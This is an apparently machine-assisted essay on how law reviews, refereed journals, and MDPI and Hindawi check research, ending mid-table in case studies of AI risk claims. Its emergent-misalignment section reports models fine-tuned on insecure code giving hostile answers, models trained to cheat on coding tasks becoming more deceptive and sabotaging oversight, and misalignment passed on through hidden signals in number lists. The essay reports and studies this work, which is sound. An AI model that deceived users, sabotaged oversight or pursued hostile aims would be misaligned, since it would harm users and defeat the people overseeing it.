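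Nearly every article written for law reviews is eventually published. Fagan (2025) estimates in *The Coming Law Review Shortage* that authors write about 5,000 articles a year for about 5,600 places. Acceptance by some law review is therefore almost no evidence of quality. Any evidence would have to come from the journal's rank, and its value would depend on how editors at the higher-ranked reviews choose articles.

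### What sways the editors

Nance and Steinberg, both former articles editors at the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review*, wrote to about 400 student-edited journals and received 191 replies from some 160 of them. They asked editors to rate how much each of 57 facts about an article or its author would influence an offer to publish, from −3 (strongly against) to +3 (strongly in favour).

| Fact about the article or author | Mean influence |
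|---|---|
| The author is highly influential in the field | +2.53 |
| The article fills a gap in the literature | +2.22 |
| The author teaches at a highly ranked law school | +1.82 |
| The author's peers have reviewed the article | +1.13 |
| The author has a graduate degree outside law | +0.43 |
| The author teaches at a poorly ranked law school | −0.50 |
| The author has no law degree | −1.52 |
| Many citations lack page numbers | −1.57 |
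| The article has many typing and grammar errors | −2.24 |

Editors reward fame much more than they punish obscurity. Nance and Steinberg take this as a sign that editors want well-known authors because other scholars will cite them, which raises the journal's standing. Judging by the scores for degrees, a graduate degree in computer science would help someone writing about AI only a little, and a computer scientist without a law degree would start at a clear disadvantage, even if the article depended on a technical claim that no student editor could judge.

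These are editors' own accounts of their motives, so they may understate influences that editors find embarrassing. Publication data point the same way. Stephen Thomson of City University of Hong Kong audited more than 4,500 articles published in the top 50 law reviews from 2014 to 2018, and described the results in Times Higher Education. He found that the higher a journal ranked, the more prestigious its authors' law schools were. On average, 7.7% of a journal's articles came from its own school, and at the *Virginia Law Review* the figure was 24%.

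Professors at prestigious schools may write better articles, and a correlation can't rule that out, although Thomson dismisses the idea as question-begging. Albert Yoon's 2013 study offers a better test because it looks at articles that professors publish in their own school's law review. According to the abstract quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Law Reviews and Home Authors*, Yoon examined more than 25,000 articles in nearly 200 law reviews. Nearly all of the reviews published more work by their own faculty than by the faculty of any other school, and other scholars cited those articles less often. If editors held every author to the same standard, articles by their own faculty should be cited about as often as the rest. Professors also contribute to the gap, since they tend to place their less-cited work in their own school's review.

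*Letterhead Bias and Blind Review*, an essay in the *Illinois Law Review*'s online edition, tests whether authors' names sway editors by comparing the five main law reviews that hid names from student readers in 2021 with similar reviews that did not. If names swayed editors, blind journals should publish more authors from lower-ranked schools. The average school rank was 55.2 at the two blind journals with close counterparts (the reviews at Washington and at California, Irvine) and 54.2 at the four they were compared with. The other three blind journals, at Harvard, Stanford and Yale, are at the top of the rankings and attract prestigious authors whether or not they hide names. The essay concludes that bias is not a significant problem, but two journals are too few to rule out a moderate effect. It also describes an informal experiment that suggests names do matter, in which a professor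 sent out the same article on two letterheads. The article drew offers from Penn and Northwestern on University of Chicago letterhead, and one offer, from Arizona, on Chicago-Kent letterhead.

Editors' politics may also affect which articles law reviews accept. *Political Ideology and the Law Review Selection Process* (2020), which covers 15 top reviews from 1990 to 2005, found that boards with more conservative editors accepted more articles by conservative authors. Editors may prefer authors who share their views, or they may follow those authors' arguments more easily. Either could affect the selection of articles on AI liability, which divides people partly along political lines. Adam Chilton, a coauthor of the study, doubted in ABA Journal's *Does ideology influence editors' law review picks* that peer review would solve the problem.

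Citations are often used to judge the results. A study that Friedman cites found that 43% of law review articles are never cited, and another found that an article in a top-ten journal is seven times as likely to be cited as one in the journal ranked 85th. Neither figure is a comparison of student-edited journals with refereed ones, and a famous journal may attract citations whatever it prints.

### The footnote check

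After accepting an article, a law review checks its footnotes far more thoroughly than most scientific journals check references. Student staff collect every source the article cites, then go through the text line by line to confirm that each source exists, each quotation matches the original, and each cited page supports the sentence it is attached to. They also format each citation according to the *Bluebook*, a citation manual of nearly 600 pages. Of the journals that answered Friedman's question about editing stages, 95% included this citation check, and at half of all journals more than five editors worked on each article.

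The check should catch misquotations, missing sources, plagiarism and invented references. Judge Richard Posner, a severe critic of student editing, called it a useful service that faculty-edited journals rarely offer. Reviewers at NeurIPS and ICLR let through references to papers that do not exist, but a student who has to find each source would notice that such a paper could not be found. But Friedman's evidence about the check is mostly opinion. In a 2005 survey by the *Harvard Law Review*, almost 70% of law faculty were at least somewhat satisfied with how students prepare articles for print. Planting false citations in manuscripts, as the *BMJ* planted errors of method, would show how many the students find.

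Because the check comes after acceptance, it leads to corrections but rarely to an article's removal. However, under Stanford Law Review's *Vol. 79 SLR AI Policy* (2026), an author may lose an acceptance over invented sources.

The check tests whether a source supports a sentence, not whether the source is right, so a false technical statement passes if some paper makes it. Student editors want a source for almost everything. When Judge Harry Edwards wrote in an article that, in his view, the Supreme Court should resolve a question in a certain way, a perplexed student editor asked him for authority. Another student editor told Friedman that the journal would probably publish fewer data-heavy articles because its staff had neither the time nor, usually, the training to verify the data.

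Friedman reports that law review authors often rewrite accepted articles in fundamental ways, sometimes after presenting them at workshops. Peer-reviewed journals forbid this because the referees approved a particular text. Rewriting can correct mistakes, but the students who chose the article may never have judged the argument that appears in print.

### What refereed journals do differently

Of the three refereed journals named above, *Regulation & Governance* publishes legal and social science research on regulation, *Computer Law & Security Review* covers technology law, and the *European Journal of Risk Regulation* covers how governments, chiefly in Europe, manage risk. Editors at journals of this kind usually send a promising submission to two or more referees. Referees and authors normally do not learn each other's names. According to Friedman, refereed journals differ from law reviews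 in that experts choose the articles and judge them blind, authors submit to one journal at a time, and decisions are slow.

Refereeing usually takes months, and a rejected author has to start again elsewhere. A journal's published average turnaround can understate this wait. Suppose an editor rejects 70% of submissions after 10 days and referees take 100 days over the other 30%. The average time to a first decision is then 37 days, but authors whose papers go to referees wait 100 days. Law reviews decide within days or weeks, but Nance and Steinberg recall that the finished article often appeared more than a year after the author accepted the offer. AI research can overtake a technical claim in that time. Many law professors post drafts online before submitting them, so readers may see the argument sooner in either system.

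Referees can also ask for a revised version before deciding, which law reviews hardly ever do because each board serves for only a year. A referee who knows the field can say that an argument has appeared before, or that it ignores the main objection to it. Refereeing takes time, and demand for it is rising. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Growth Always Good News* (2026), journals on ScholarOne, a widely used submission system, received 33% more manuscripts in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after growth of 17% the year before. Refereed journals still receive fewer submissions than leading law reviews, which each get thousands every submission season, compared with 650 to 700 a year at the *American Sociological Review* and over 1,500 at the *American Political Science Review*, according to *The Coming Law Review Shortage*.

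Referees also miss a lot, as the *BMJ* trials showed, and they seldom look up every footnote.

### One liability article, two processes

Suppose an article proposes strict liability for developers of advanced AI systems, so that a developer would pay for the harm its system causes even if it had been careful. Its argument is that negligence law requires an injured person to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, but technical research shows that no known precaution reliably removes certain dangerous behaviour from these systems. A careful developer could therefore cause serious harm without being negligent, and the victim would get nothing. Strict liability would compensate such victims and give developers a reason to delay risky releases.

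For its technical step, the article cites a preprint whose authors deliberately trained a harmful behaviour into ten models and found that it survived safety training in nine.

| Claim in the article | Student footnote check | Referees with legal or policy training |
|---|---|---|
| The cited court decisions state the negligence rule as described | Tested, decision by decision | Tested where a referee knows the decisions |
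| Nobody has made this proposal before | Tested by a search for earlier articles, if the journal runs one | Tested well by a specialist |
| The preprint reports that the behaviour survived in nine of ten models | Tested | Seldom tested |
| The preprint's experiment was sound | Not tested | Not tested without a technical referee |
| Commercial systems could behave this way when nobody has planted the behaviour | Not tested, unless the article credits the preprint with this claim | Perhaps questioned, but hard to test without a technical referee |
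| Strict liability would make developers delay risky releases | Tested only for a supporting source | Tested, best by an economist or a scholar of regulation |

A student reading the preprint would notice if the article said that models had developed the behaviour on their own, because the preprint describes how its authors planted it. But the article might describe the experiment accurately and then add its own claim that developers cannot make such systems safe. If the student asked for a footnote, the author could cite another preprint that draws the same conclusion, and the footnote would be accurate even if both preprints were wrong.

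Legal referees would examine the reasoning more closely. They might object that negligence law can treat releasing a system nobody knows how to make safe as careless in itself, which would make the gap smaller than the article claims. A student editor with three semesters of law school could easily miss this serious objection. Referees might also ask whether finding the behaviour in nine out of ten models in a laboratory justifies a rule for a whole industry. But they would have to follow the technical literature to know whether a newer training method removes the behaviour. If both referees are lawyers, probably nobody examines the technical step.

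Other scholars may have tested the argument informally. Law professors circulate drafts and thank their readers in an opening footnote, and Tietz and Price (2021), in *Acknowledgements as a Window into Legal Academia*, treat these footnotes as evidence of informal peer review. If the footnote in the liability article thanks people who work on safety training, the technical step has probably had some scrutiny, but readers can't tell what those people said or whether the author acted on their comments.

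### Friedman's reforms and the case for student editing

Friedman's main proposals are these:

- Editors should not see authors' names, and professors should not submit to their own school's review.
- Authors should have only ten or fifteen submissions open at a time or, better, should have to accept the first offer they receive.
- Journals should obtain peer reviews and share them, so that a report travels with the article from one journal to the next.
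- A board should be able to ask for revisions and leave its successor to accept the result.

Peer review at law journals depends on limiting simultaneous submissions. If thirty journals are considering the same manuscript, thirty editors may ask experts to referee it, though only one journal can publish it. In a survey of some 2,000 professors, students and practitioners that Friedman cites, large majorities in every group wanted peer review, but professors and students generally opposed having to accept the first offer. The nearest thing to a trial began in 2008, when the *South Carolina Law Review* experimented with outside reviews and then set up a network through which journals could share them. Its reviewers included judges and practising lawyers as well as academics.

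Defenders of the present system say that it teaches students to write, edit and check evidence closely, and that their unpaid work makes it possible to publish thousands of articles a year. *Academic Freedom of Law Reviews* (2025), a post on the constitutional law blog Balkinization, adds that the discipline has delegated its editorial judgment to students, who should therefore be free to exercise it without pressure from faculty. Friedman himself offers what he calls a perverse defence. Lower-ranked journals screen manuscripts for the ones above them, so good articles tend to rise, and online drafts let experts judge the work whatever the journal decides. William Baude, another law professor, similarly argues that readers sort good work from bad after publication.

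Readers filter claims best when they can judge them. Other law professors will soon attack a weak reading of negligence law, but they are little better than the student editors at spotting a mistaken claim about safety training. They may repeat the mistake, and later articles can then cite a law review for it.

In 2011, several leading law reviews promised authors at least seven days to consider an offer, but six years later Friedman found that such policies were still exceptional. On its *Article Submissions* page, Stanford Law Review makes the same promise and says it hides authors' identities from voting editors until the final vote. Most recent policy changes concern AI. California Law Review's *AI Author Policy* (2026) requires authors of accepted work to sign an agreement on using and disclosing AI. Law reviews will be able to collect such disclosures through the shared submission form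 from 2027, according to Scholastica's *New Law Review AI Disclosure Feature*. AI-written articles do not yet seem common in top reviews. Julian Nyarko ran the detector Pangram on 273 articles from 2025 and found signs of AI text in nine, according to Leiter Reports' *How often is AI being used to write (some or all of)* (2026).

Fagan expects AI to raise the number of manuscripts to about 8,000 a year. With 5,600 places, 30% would go unpublished, and acceptance by any law review would begin to be some evidence of a paper's quality. He doubts that law reviews will adopt peer review in response. He predicts that editors will rely more on authors' prestige, use software to sort submissions and consult faculty to a limited extent.

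Law reviews could get a technical opinion without Friedman's larger reforms. Once an author has accepted an offer, only one journal is handling the article, so experts would not duplicate each other's work. While students check the footnotes, the board could ask a machine learning researcher to read the few pages on which the legal argument depends. This review would lead to corrections more often than it stopped publication, unless the board could also withdraw its offer over a false technical premise, as Stanford's board can over invented sources.

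## Fast, high-volume publishing: MDPI and Hindawi

Unlike a law review, which prints a limited number of articles a year, an online journal that charges its authors can publish any number, and its publisher earns more with every paper it accepts. Under this model, called gold open access, readers pay nothing, and the author (or the author's university or funder) pays an article processing charge once the journal accepts the paper. MDPI (the Multidisciplinary Digital Publishing Institute) and Frontiers grew very large this way, as did Hindawi until its collapse in 2023.

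### Who pays and who edits

MDPI received 669,144 manuscripts in 2025, according to *The MDPI Annual Report 2025*. *The Issue with Special Issues* (Crosetto, Gómez Barreiro and Hanson, 2026) uses €2,000 as a conservative estimate of a typical publication charge. At that price, accepting one more manuscript in every hundred would bring MDPI about €13 million a year. A publisher also has a reason to reject bad work, because if it accepts too much, it may lose its place in the indexes that universities trust, and then lose its authors.

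Growth on this scale requires many editors and reviewers, and special issues help supply both. A guest editor, usually unpaid, takes on a theme, invites colleagues to write for it and helps find reviewers. In return, they gain prestige and a convenient place to publish. Crosetto and colleagues counted more than 200,000 guest editors in their data. MDPI and Frontiers ask prospective guest editors for an expression of interest of up to 350 words, whereas the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* asks for an outline of about 5,500 words.

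There may be innocent reasons why special issues are faster and reject fewer papers. Invited papers usually fit the theme, and the guest editor already knows who could review them. But guest editors have reasons to be lenient with people they invited, and they need enough papers to fill the issue (MDPI suggests at least ten).

### Five measures of publishers

The broadest data come from *The strain on scientific publishing* (2024), in which Hanson, Gómez Barreiro and colleagues counted articles in journals covered by both Scopus and Web of Science, two large indexes. The total rose from about 1.92 million in 2016 to 2.82 million in 2022, while the number of new PhDs, a rough guide to how many people could review the articles, did not keep pace.

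They then compared publishers on five measures: the number of articles, the share in special issues, the average time from submission to acceptance, the rejection rate and "impact inflation". Impact inflation is a journal's citations per article divided by a ranking score that limits how much credit the journal can get from any one source. A high ratio suggests that a small group of journals, perhaps including the journal itself, supplies many of the citations.

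| Publisher, 2022 | Articles | Growth since 2016 | Share in special issues | Days to acceptance | Rejection rate | Impact inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPI | 264,000 | 1,080% | 88% | 37 | 40% | 5.4 |
| Frontiers | 114,000 | 675% | 69% | 72 | 48% | 4.0 |
| Hindawi | 39,000 | 139% | 62% | 83 | 74% | 5.0 |
| BMC | 44,000 | 73% | 10% | 162 | no data | 3.9 |
| PLOS | 19,000 | −23% | 1% | 198 | 59% | 2.6 |
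| Elsevier | 498,000 | 41% | no data | 134 | 71% | 4.0 |

Charging authors does not by itself make reviewing fast. BMC and PLOS also charge authors, but they publish few special issues and take more than five months to accept a paper. Most publishers accepted special issue papers faster than regular ones. At MDPI and Hindawi, the only publishers with suitable data, journals that relied more on special issues also rejected fewer submissions. This comparison doesn't control for the quality of submissions, so it can't show whether guest editors applied lower standards or received better papers.

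Acceptance times also became more uniform at the three publishers that relied on special issues. A paper that needs a new experiment should take longer to revise than one that needs a clearer paragraph. If nearly all papers take about the same time, the publisher's timetable may be limiting what reviewers can ask for.

The rejection rates deserve the least trust. Hindawi reported the highest rate in the table, 74%, in the same year that it discovered organised manipulation of its reviewing. Publishers define rejection differently, and Hindawi didn't explain how it calculated its rate. Even an accurate rate depends on the quality of submissions, so a journal that receives thousands of very weak manuscripts can reject most of them and still accept many bad papers.

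### How Hindawi collapsed

Wiley, a much older publisher, bought Hindawi in January 2021 for $298 million, according to Journalology's *Delisted*. By then, Hindawi's special issue papers were already clearing peer review unusually quickly compared with its regular papers. The publishing analyst Christos Petrou calculated from Hindawi's records that special issue papers cleared review about a week faster until 2019. The gap had grown to 38 days by the second quarter of 2020 and was 56 days in 2022, when special issue papers took 67 days and regular papers took 123.

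*Beware ballooning publication rates, says research fraudbuster* (Times Higher Education, 2022) reports that *Wireless Communications and Mobile Computing* went from about 200 papers a year to 2,429 in part of 2022, largely through special issues. Nick Wise, the fraudbuster of the title and then a researcher at the University of Cambridge, noticed that ten of the 40 papers in one of the journal's special issues, on AI-driven energy harvesting, had arrived on the same day from nearly identical email addresses at a university where none of the authors worked.

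In April 2022 one of Hindawi's chief editors raised concerns about a special issue, and the publisher began to investigate. That September it announced that it would retract 511 papers from 16 journals, according to Retraction Watch (2022), a news site that tracks withdrawn papers. Investigators had found the same text in different reviews, a few people who reviewed a great deal, and reviews that came back extremely quickly. Hindawi suspected that rings of reviewers and editors had colluded to get papers published. Some of the manuscripts seemed to come from paper mills, businesses that produce fraudulent papers for paying authors. Hindawi chose these first 511 papers based on reviewer activity alone, so the retractions show that the review was corrupt, but not necessarily that every result was false.

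Hindawi then stopped publishing special issues for three months. Times Higher Education reported that in March 2023 Clarivate removed 82 journals from its Web of Science index, including 19 of Hindawi's. Those 19 published about half of Hindawi's articles. A delisted journal loses its impact factor, a measure of average citations that many universities use in hiring and promotion, so authors tend to submit elsewhere. Wiley later closed four journals that paper mills had heavily compromised.

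Hindawi had retracted more than 8,000 papers in 2023 by December, more than all publishers combined had retracted in any earlier year, according to Retraction Watch's *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023). Wiley expected to lose $35–40 million in revenue over its financial year. Retraction Watch also reported that Wiley would drop the Hindawi name and merge the roughly 200 remaining journals into its own list. The total has since reached about 11,300 retractions, according to James Heathers's *The Hindawi Files. Part 2*.

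Guest editing has caused similar trouble at Elsevier, an older publisher. Between June and August 2026, Elsevier retracted 120 papers from special issues of its *International Journal of Biological Macromolecules* because of manipulated review, according to Retraction Watch's *Biology journal pulls 100+ articles and counting from special issues* (2026). The journal had roughly doubled its output between 2023 and 2024. Fabian Wittmers, a researcher at Oregon State University, had reported 352 suspicious papers in the journal, but only one was among the 120. Elsevier and Wittmers may have been looking for different things, but the small overlap still suggests that neither had found most of the problem papers.

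### Why the speed gap was a warning

Publishers differ in speed for many ordinary reasons, such as their fields and the size of their staff. Most of these can't explain Hindawi's gap, which was between regular papers and special issues at the same publisher. Petrou considers a week's difference normal for invited papers. The time for regular papers stayed fairly steady while the time for special issues fell sharply, so the gap must have come from a change in special issues rather than slower handling of regular papers during the pandemic.

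A review ring would produce this pattern because it removes the slow steps. An honest editor may have to invite several people before two agree to review, and then wait while they find time. A reviewer who belongs to a ring agrees at once, pastes in a standard report and asks for few changes. Hindawi's investigators later found such reports. Signs of the problem were already in the records in mid-2020, two years before the investigation began.

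The gap was a reason to read the reviews, but it could not have shown which papers were fraudulent, and honest changes, such as giving special issues more staff, might also have widened it. The pattern did not appear at all in overall averages. In Hanson and colleagues' table, Hindawi's average of 83 days makes it look more careful than Frontiers, at 72 days, or MDPI, at 37.

The same test wouldn't work at MDPI, which handles nearly everything quickly and so has no slower route for comparison. A reader commenting on Petrou's article pointed out that MDPI has standardised its times so thoroughly that its journals hardly differ. Petrou also discusses *Frontiers in Oncology*, which took 77 days to accept a paper in July 2022 and close to 120 in late 2024. Its output fell by half over the same two years. He thinks the publisher probably added checks after seeing what happened at Hindawi, though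 he has no inside information.

### MDPI's process and its defence

MDPI published 261,576 articles in 2025 and reports a rejection rate above 60%. Hanson and colleagues calculated a rate of 40% for 2022. If the two figures are comparable, MDPI has become considerably stricter. Its output supports that reading, since it fell from about 295,000 articles in 2022 even though the two rates imply that submissions rose. But the overall rate combines manuscripts that staff or editors rejected before review with those rejected after it, so initial screening may explain more of the rise than peer review does.

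The median time from submission to publication was six weeks in 2025, of which review and revision took about five. That is close to the 37-day average of 2022. MDPI's own account, *MDPI Editorial Process*, explains how it fits everything in:

1. Staff check the manuscript for completeness and ethical problems, and draw up a list of possible reviewers, some of whom the authors may have suggested.
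2. An academic editor, a researcher who does not work for MDPI, decides whether the paper deserves review and approves or changes the list.
3. Reviewers generally have seven to ten days, and MDPI collects at least two reports.
4. Authors have five days for a minor revision or ten for a major one.
5. Reviewers who asked for major changes have three days to read the new version. The academic editor then decides.

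The review, major revision and second reading together take 20 to 23 days, leaving about two weeks for everything else, and MDPI allows extensions at each stage. This schedule is tight but feasible. Reviewers in the *BMJ* trial spent less than two hours on a manuscript, so much of a paper's time at a slow journal is spent waiting. The amount of reviewing MDPI needs from each person is also feasible. Two reports on each published article come to about 523,000, or 2.5 for each of its 209,903 reviewers, though reports on rejected papers would raise the average.

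The ten days for a major revision are harder to defend. Authors can rewrite a discussion or rerun a small analysis in that time, but they can seldom recruit new participants or collect a new dataset. Reviewers who know the schedule may not ask for either. FAccT gave its authors three and a half weeks, which is still short.

MDPI defends its review process in *Maintaining High-Quality Peer Review Across Over 475 Open Access Journals* (2025). It says that two or more independent reviewers read each paper, an academic editor makes the decision, and staff check for plagiarism, conflicts of interest and other irregularities. These are real checks, and MDPI also withholds information about publication charges from the editors who decide. If an editor wants to accept a paper that a reviewer would reject, a second editor makes the final decision.

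The number of reports is a poor measure of how thorough they are. At the detection rate from the *BMJ* trials, two reviewers would miss about half of a paper's major errors. A rule requiring two reports and an outside editor also fails if a ring supplies all three people, as appears to have happened at Hindawi. MDPI has some protection because its staff draw up the reviewer list and look for templated reports, and an editor-in-chief or board member must approve each guest editor. MDPI also bans AI-written reviews, but conferences have found such bans hard to enforce. For each good report, it gives the reviewer a voucher for 100 Swiss francs toward publishing with MDPI. This makes many reviewers potential customers, although the voucher does not depend on their recommendation.

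*Owning What Can Quit* (2026), which classifies mass resignations by journal editors, attributes those at MDPI's *Nutrients* in 2018 and *Publications* in 2023, and one at a section of a Frontiers journal, to pressure to publish more. At *Nutrients*, the publisher did not reverse the disputed decision. Two MDPI episodes among 500 journals are weak evidence about the rest, especially since editors who disagree with a publisher can leave quietly. But they do show that some editors who were supposed to have the final say over papers felt that the publisher was setting the pace of publication.

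### What public review reports can reveal

MDPI publishes the review reports and the authors' replies beside an article if the authors agree. It never publishes reports on rejected papers. A reader could therefore find careless reviewing in the public reports, but couldn't use them to measure how often reviewers stopped bad work.

When judging a single paper, the reviewer reports can be more useful than the journal's name. Computer science, mathematics, the social sciences and the humanities together make up about 13% of MDPI's portfolio, and research on AI ethics or governance could fit in any of them. Suppose the dosing paper, which argues from a chatbot's 8% error rate to a company's legal duty, appeared in a special issue on AI in healthcare. A reader could check whether either reviewer asked where the 500 questions came from or whether patients ask similar ones. If both reports deal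 only with wording and missing references, they give no sign that the reviewers tested the paper's central argument. If a reviewer did raise the problem, the authors' reply would show whether they found new evidence or only added a sentence about limitations.

The reports might also show that neither reviewer knew negligence law, since MDPI's staff have only a few days to find someone who does.

### Guest editors who publish their own papers

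Crosetto and colleagues examined 110,912 special issues published from 2015 to 2025 by MDPI, Frontiers, BMC, the Royal Society and Springer Nature's Discover journals, and matched guest editors' names against authors' names. In journals with at least one heavily self-authored issue, guest editors had written about one in seven of the papers in their own special issues, excluding editorials.

Guest editors who are experts on the theme may have good reason to contribute, so Crosetto and colleagues flagged only special issues in which guest editors wrote more than a third of the papers. About 14% of MDPI's special issues exceeded this limit, compared with 9% of Frontiers' and 24% of BMC's. However, MDPI publishes so many special issues that it accounts for 87% of those above the limit, about 1,100 a year.

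MDPI replied in *Clarifying Editorial Oversight and Safeguards in Special Issues* (2026) that an independent board member handles papers by guest editors and their collaborators, and that the guest editors take no part. MDPI says it also monitors the 25% limit on guest editors' share of papers recommended by the Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ), and that a single guest editor's paper can exceed this limit in an issue of only three. That is a fair point, and it is partly why Crosetto and colleagues used a limit of one third. But they still found thousands of issues above that higher limit, so MDPI's stated policy clearly did not keep issues within 25% for much of the period.

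An independent editor removes the most direct conflict of interest. Crosetto and colleagues argue that a subtler one remains, because a publisher that rejects a guest editor's paper may lose that person's free work and contacts. They counted how often this conflict arises but did not compare the quality of these papers with others, so they could not tell how often it lets a weak paper through. Their count may also be too low, because MDPI, Frontiers and Elsevier remove the special issue label from articles when an issue attracts too few papers, which hides the guest editor's role from later readers.

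Rules seem to help when an index enforces them. The share of papers by guest editors fell sharply between 2023 and 2024, after the DOAJ threatened to drop journals that exceeded its 25% limit. Special issues also fell from 62% of MDPI's output in 2024 to about 55% in 2025.

### What indexers and national assessors decided

Clarivate has continued to act against individual journals. In its 2025 citation reports, 20 journals lost their impact factors for excessive self-citation or citing each other too heavily, and MDPI was among the publishers affected, according to Retraction Watch's *Clarivate removes hold on mega-journal Heliyon after internal audit, 650+ retractions*. Clarivate also delisted *Cureus*, a fast medical journal it had put on hold over article quality, and lifted a similar hold on *Heliyon* after an internal audit and more than 650 retractions. The citation penalties address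 how journals earn their rankings and don't test whether reviewers catch errors.

Most of MDPI's journals remain in good standing. Web of Science indexed 329 of them at the end of 2025, up from 298 a year earlier. In June 2026, Scopus gave citation scores to 363 of them, according to an MDPI announcement published by the publishers' association ALPSP (2026).

Finland took a much harsher view. Its Publication Forum, which rates journals for the country's researchers, moved 271 MDPI and Frontiers journals to level 0, its lowest rating, from the start of 2025. Publication Forum's *Grey area journals to level 0* (2024) explained that such journals charge authors and aim to publish more while spending as little time as possible on editorial work and quality assessment. Aalto University advised its researchers to avoid the downgraded journals and ended its discount agreements with both publishers.

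MDPI, which owned 187 of the 271, objected in its *Statement on JUFO's Reclassification of MDPI Journals* (2025) that downgrading so many journals at once looked like a judgement on publishers rather than on each journal. The objection is partly fair, because the Forum downgraded this group by default. But expert panels could ask for exceptions, and Publication Forum's *Changes to the classification* (2024) records that 16 MDPI and 22 Frontiers journals were exempted this way. Such a default will be unfair to some careful editors, but it takes less work than auditing hundreds of journals.

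The Forum scheduled a new evaluation of its ratings for 2026, and in June 2026 it removed the list of downgraded journals from its original announcement. An article on AI governance in an MDPI journal may therefore count as indexed, peer-reviewed research in Web of Science and as a level 0 publication in Finland, whether or not anyone has checked the article itself.

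## Three AI risk claims followed from release to correction or confirmation

Other researchers have examined a few AI risk claims closely enough to show which errors each kind of checking catches and how long it takes. Of the three claims here, one reached the public in a preprint that later passed review twice, one in a university working paper that no journal had refereed, and one in a refereed conference paper that relied on guesses for figures that only a company knew.

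### Emergent misalignment

On 24 February 2025, Jan Betley of the research group Truthful AI and his colleagues posted a preprint called *Emergent Misalignment*. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, by training it further on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. According to Nature Asia, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. When asked a set of questions unrelated to code, it also gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humanity, while the original model gave no such answers.

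Betley's team ran controls to find the cause. A model trained on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a security class did not turn hostile elsewhere. Models trained to obey harmful requests ("jailbroken") also behaved differently from the insecure-code models. Both results suggest that the insecure-code models had picked up something like bad intent from their examples, and had not merely lost their safety training. However, the 20% figure came from eight questions that the team had chosen. On 48 others fixed in advance, misaligned answers were much rarer, at around 3% or less for every model but GPT-4o.

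Other teams replicated the finding within four months, helped by the code and data that Betley and colleagues had published. Betley and colleagues describe the replications in the *Peer Review File*, the referees' reports and authors' replies that *Nature* later released. Edward Turner's team trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. They found the effect in three families of downloadable models, the smallest model having half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). An OpenAI team found it after training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and also found it in a version of GPT-4o without safety training.

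James Chua's team reported a 48% misalignment rate for the newer GPT-4.1 after training it on the original insecure code, but Betley was also on that team, so the replication was not independent. The work by Turner's team and by OpenAI is stronger confirmation because those researchers had less stake in the original result.

The follow-up studies also found limits to the effect. OpenAI's team mixed good and bad examples and found that insecure code caused misalignment only when at least three quarters of the examples were bad, though a quarter was enough with medical advice. A company that accidentally let a few bad examples into a large dataset would therefore probably not see the effect. The same team trained models to cheat on real coding tasks, which is closer to what happens in practice. Betley and colleagues tell the referees in one reply that this training did not cause broad misalignment,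 and in another they cite it as a form of emergent misalignment close to real life. Both descriptions are defensible, because the models had become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but a reader who saw only the second would be more alarmed.

ICML's submission deadline was 30 January, before the preprint came out, so its reviewers were judging the paper while outsiders were starting to test it. ICML published the paper at its July 2025 meeting. On 14 January 2026, *Nature* published a rewritten version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). *Nature*'s referees made many requests, and the replies show which ones led to new evidence.

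| What the referees asked for | What Betley and colleagues did |
|---|---|
| Tests in fields other than code | Cited the follow-up studies |
| Tests at lower "temperature", a setting that makes a model's answers less random | Ran them, and found the effect at every temperature, with no clear pattern |
| Controls for a similar experiment with lists of "evil" numbers such as 666 | Ran two, and found no misalignment in either |
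| A check of the AI model that graded the answers | Pointed to their existing tests of the grader and their own reading of its ratings |
| Defences against the effect | Summarised the follow-up studies |
| A different name for the effect | Refused, and added a note defending the name |

One referee recommended acceptance after the first revision. Another still had substantial reservations and argued that the finding was unsurprising. Earlier work had found a single internal "direction" that controls whether a model refuses requests, so the referee thought fine-tuning on any unsafe data might simply switch refusals off. Betley and colleagues answered that a model that stops refusing obeys people with bad intentions, whereas theirs gave harmful answers to harmless questions. Their comparison with jailbroken models, which was in the paper before the referee raised the point, supports them.

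The referee's objection to the name was stronger. Betley and colleagues defended "emergent" with a machine learning definition, under which an ability is emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. But they also reported that Turner's team had found the effect in every model tested, including the smallest. Although the effect mostly grows with model size, that is a weaker property than the definition requires.

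Formal review improved the paper by prompting the new controls, a clearer line between misuse and misalignment, and a structure in which each experiment tests a stated hypothesis. A third referee, who had co-reviewed the paper with one of the others, reported that the code ran, which is more than most conference reviewers check. But the evidence that the effect extends beyond code and numbers came from other teams' preprints. The sceptical referee objected that this work had not been peer reviewed, but *Nature*'s editor told the authors that they could cite it instead of repeating it. On this question, the journal relied on informal checking that had already taken place.

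Later work has mostly refined the finding. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across test questions. They could predict differences between questions from the model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning. A single percentage from eight questions therefore reflects the questions as much as the model. *Nature* also published *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, which shares some authors with the original paper. The researchers reused the insecure-code data to make GPT-4.1 misaligned, had it generate lists of numbers, and removed numbers with bad associations. Training on the remaining numbers could still make another model misaligned.

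### The 80% ransomware figure

On 10 April 2025, Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a research group at MIT's business school, issued the working paper *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025). The paper stated that AI drove 80% of attacks in 2023 and 2024 that used ransomware, malicious software that locks or steals a victim's data to extort payment. Two of the four authors were affiliated with MIT, and the other two worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

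The figure comes from counting 2,272 of 2,811 attacks as linked to AI. Siegel and colleagues labelled eight criminal groups as AI users and counted every attack by those groups, without looking for AI in individual attacks. Under this method, a group that once used a chatbot to write an email would have all its attacks for the year counted.

Another table in the paper, which lists attacks by the ten leading "AI associated" groups, reveals a problem with the denominator too.

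| Group | Attacks in 2024 | Counted in the 80% |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | Yes |
| RansomHub | 548 | Yes |
| Play | 340 | No |
| Akira | 314 | Yes |
| Medusa | 199 | No |
| BlackBasta | 189 | Yes |
| ALPHV (BlackCat) | 155 | Yes |
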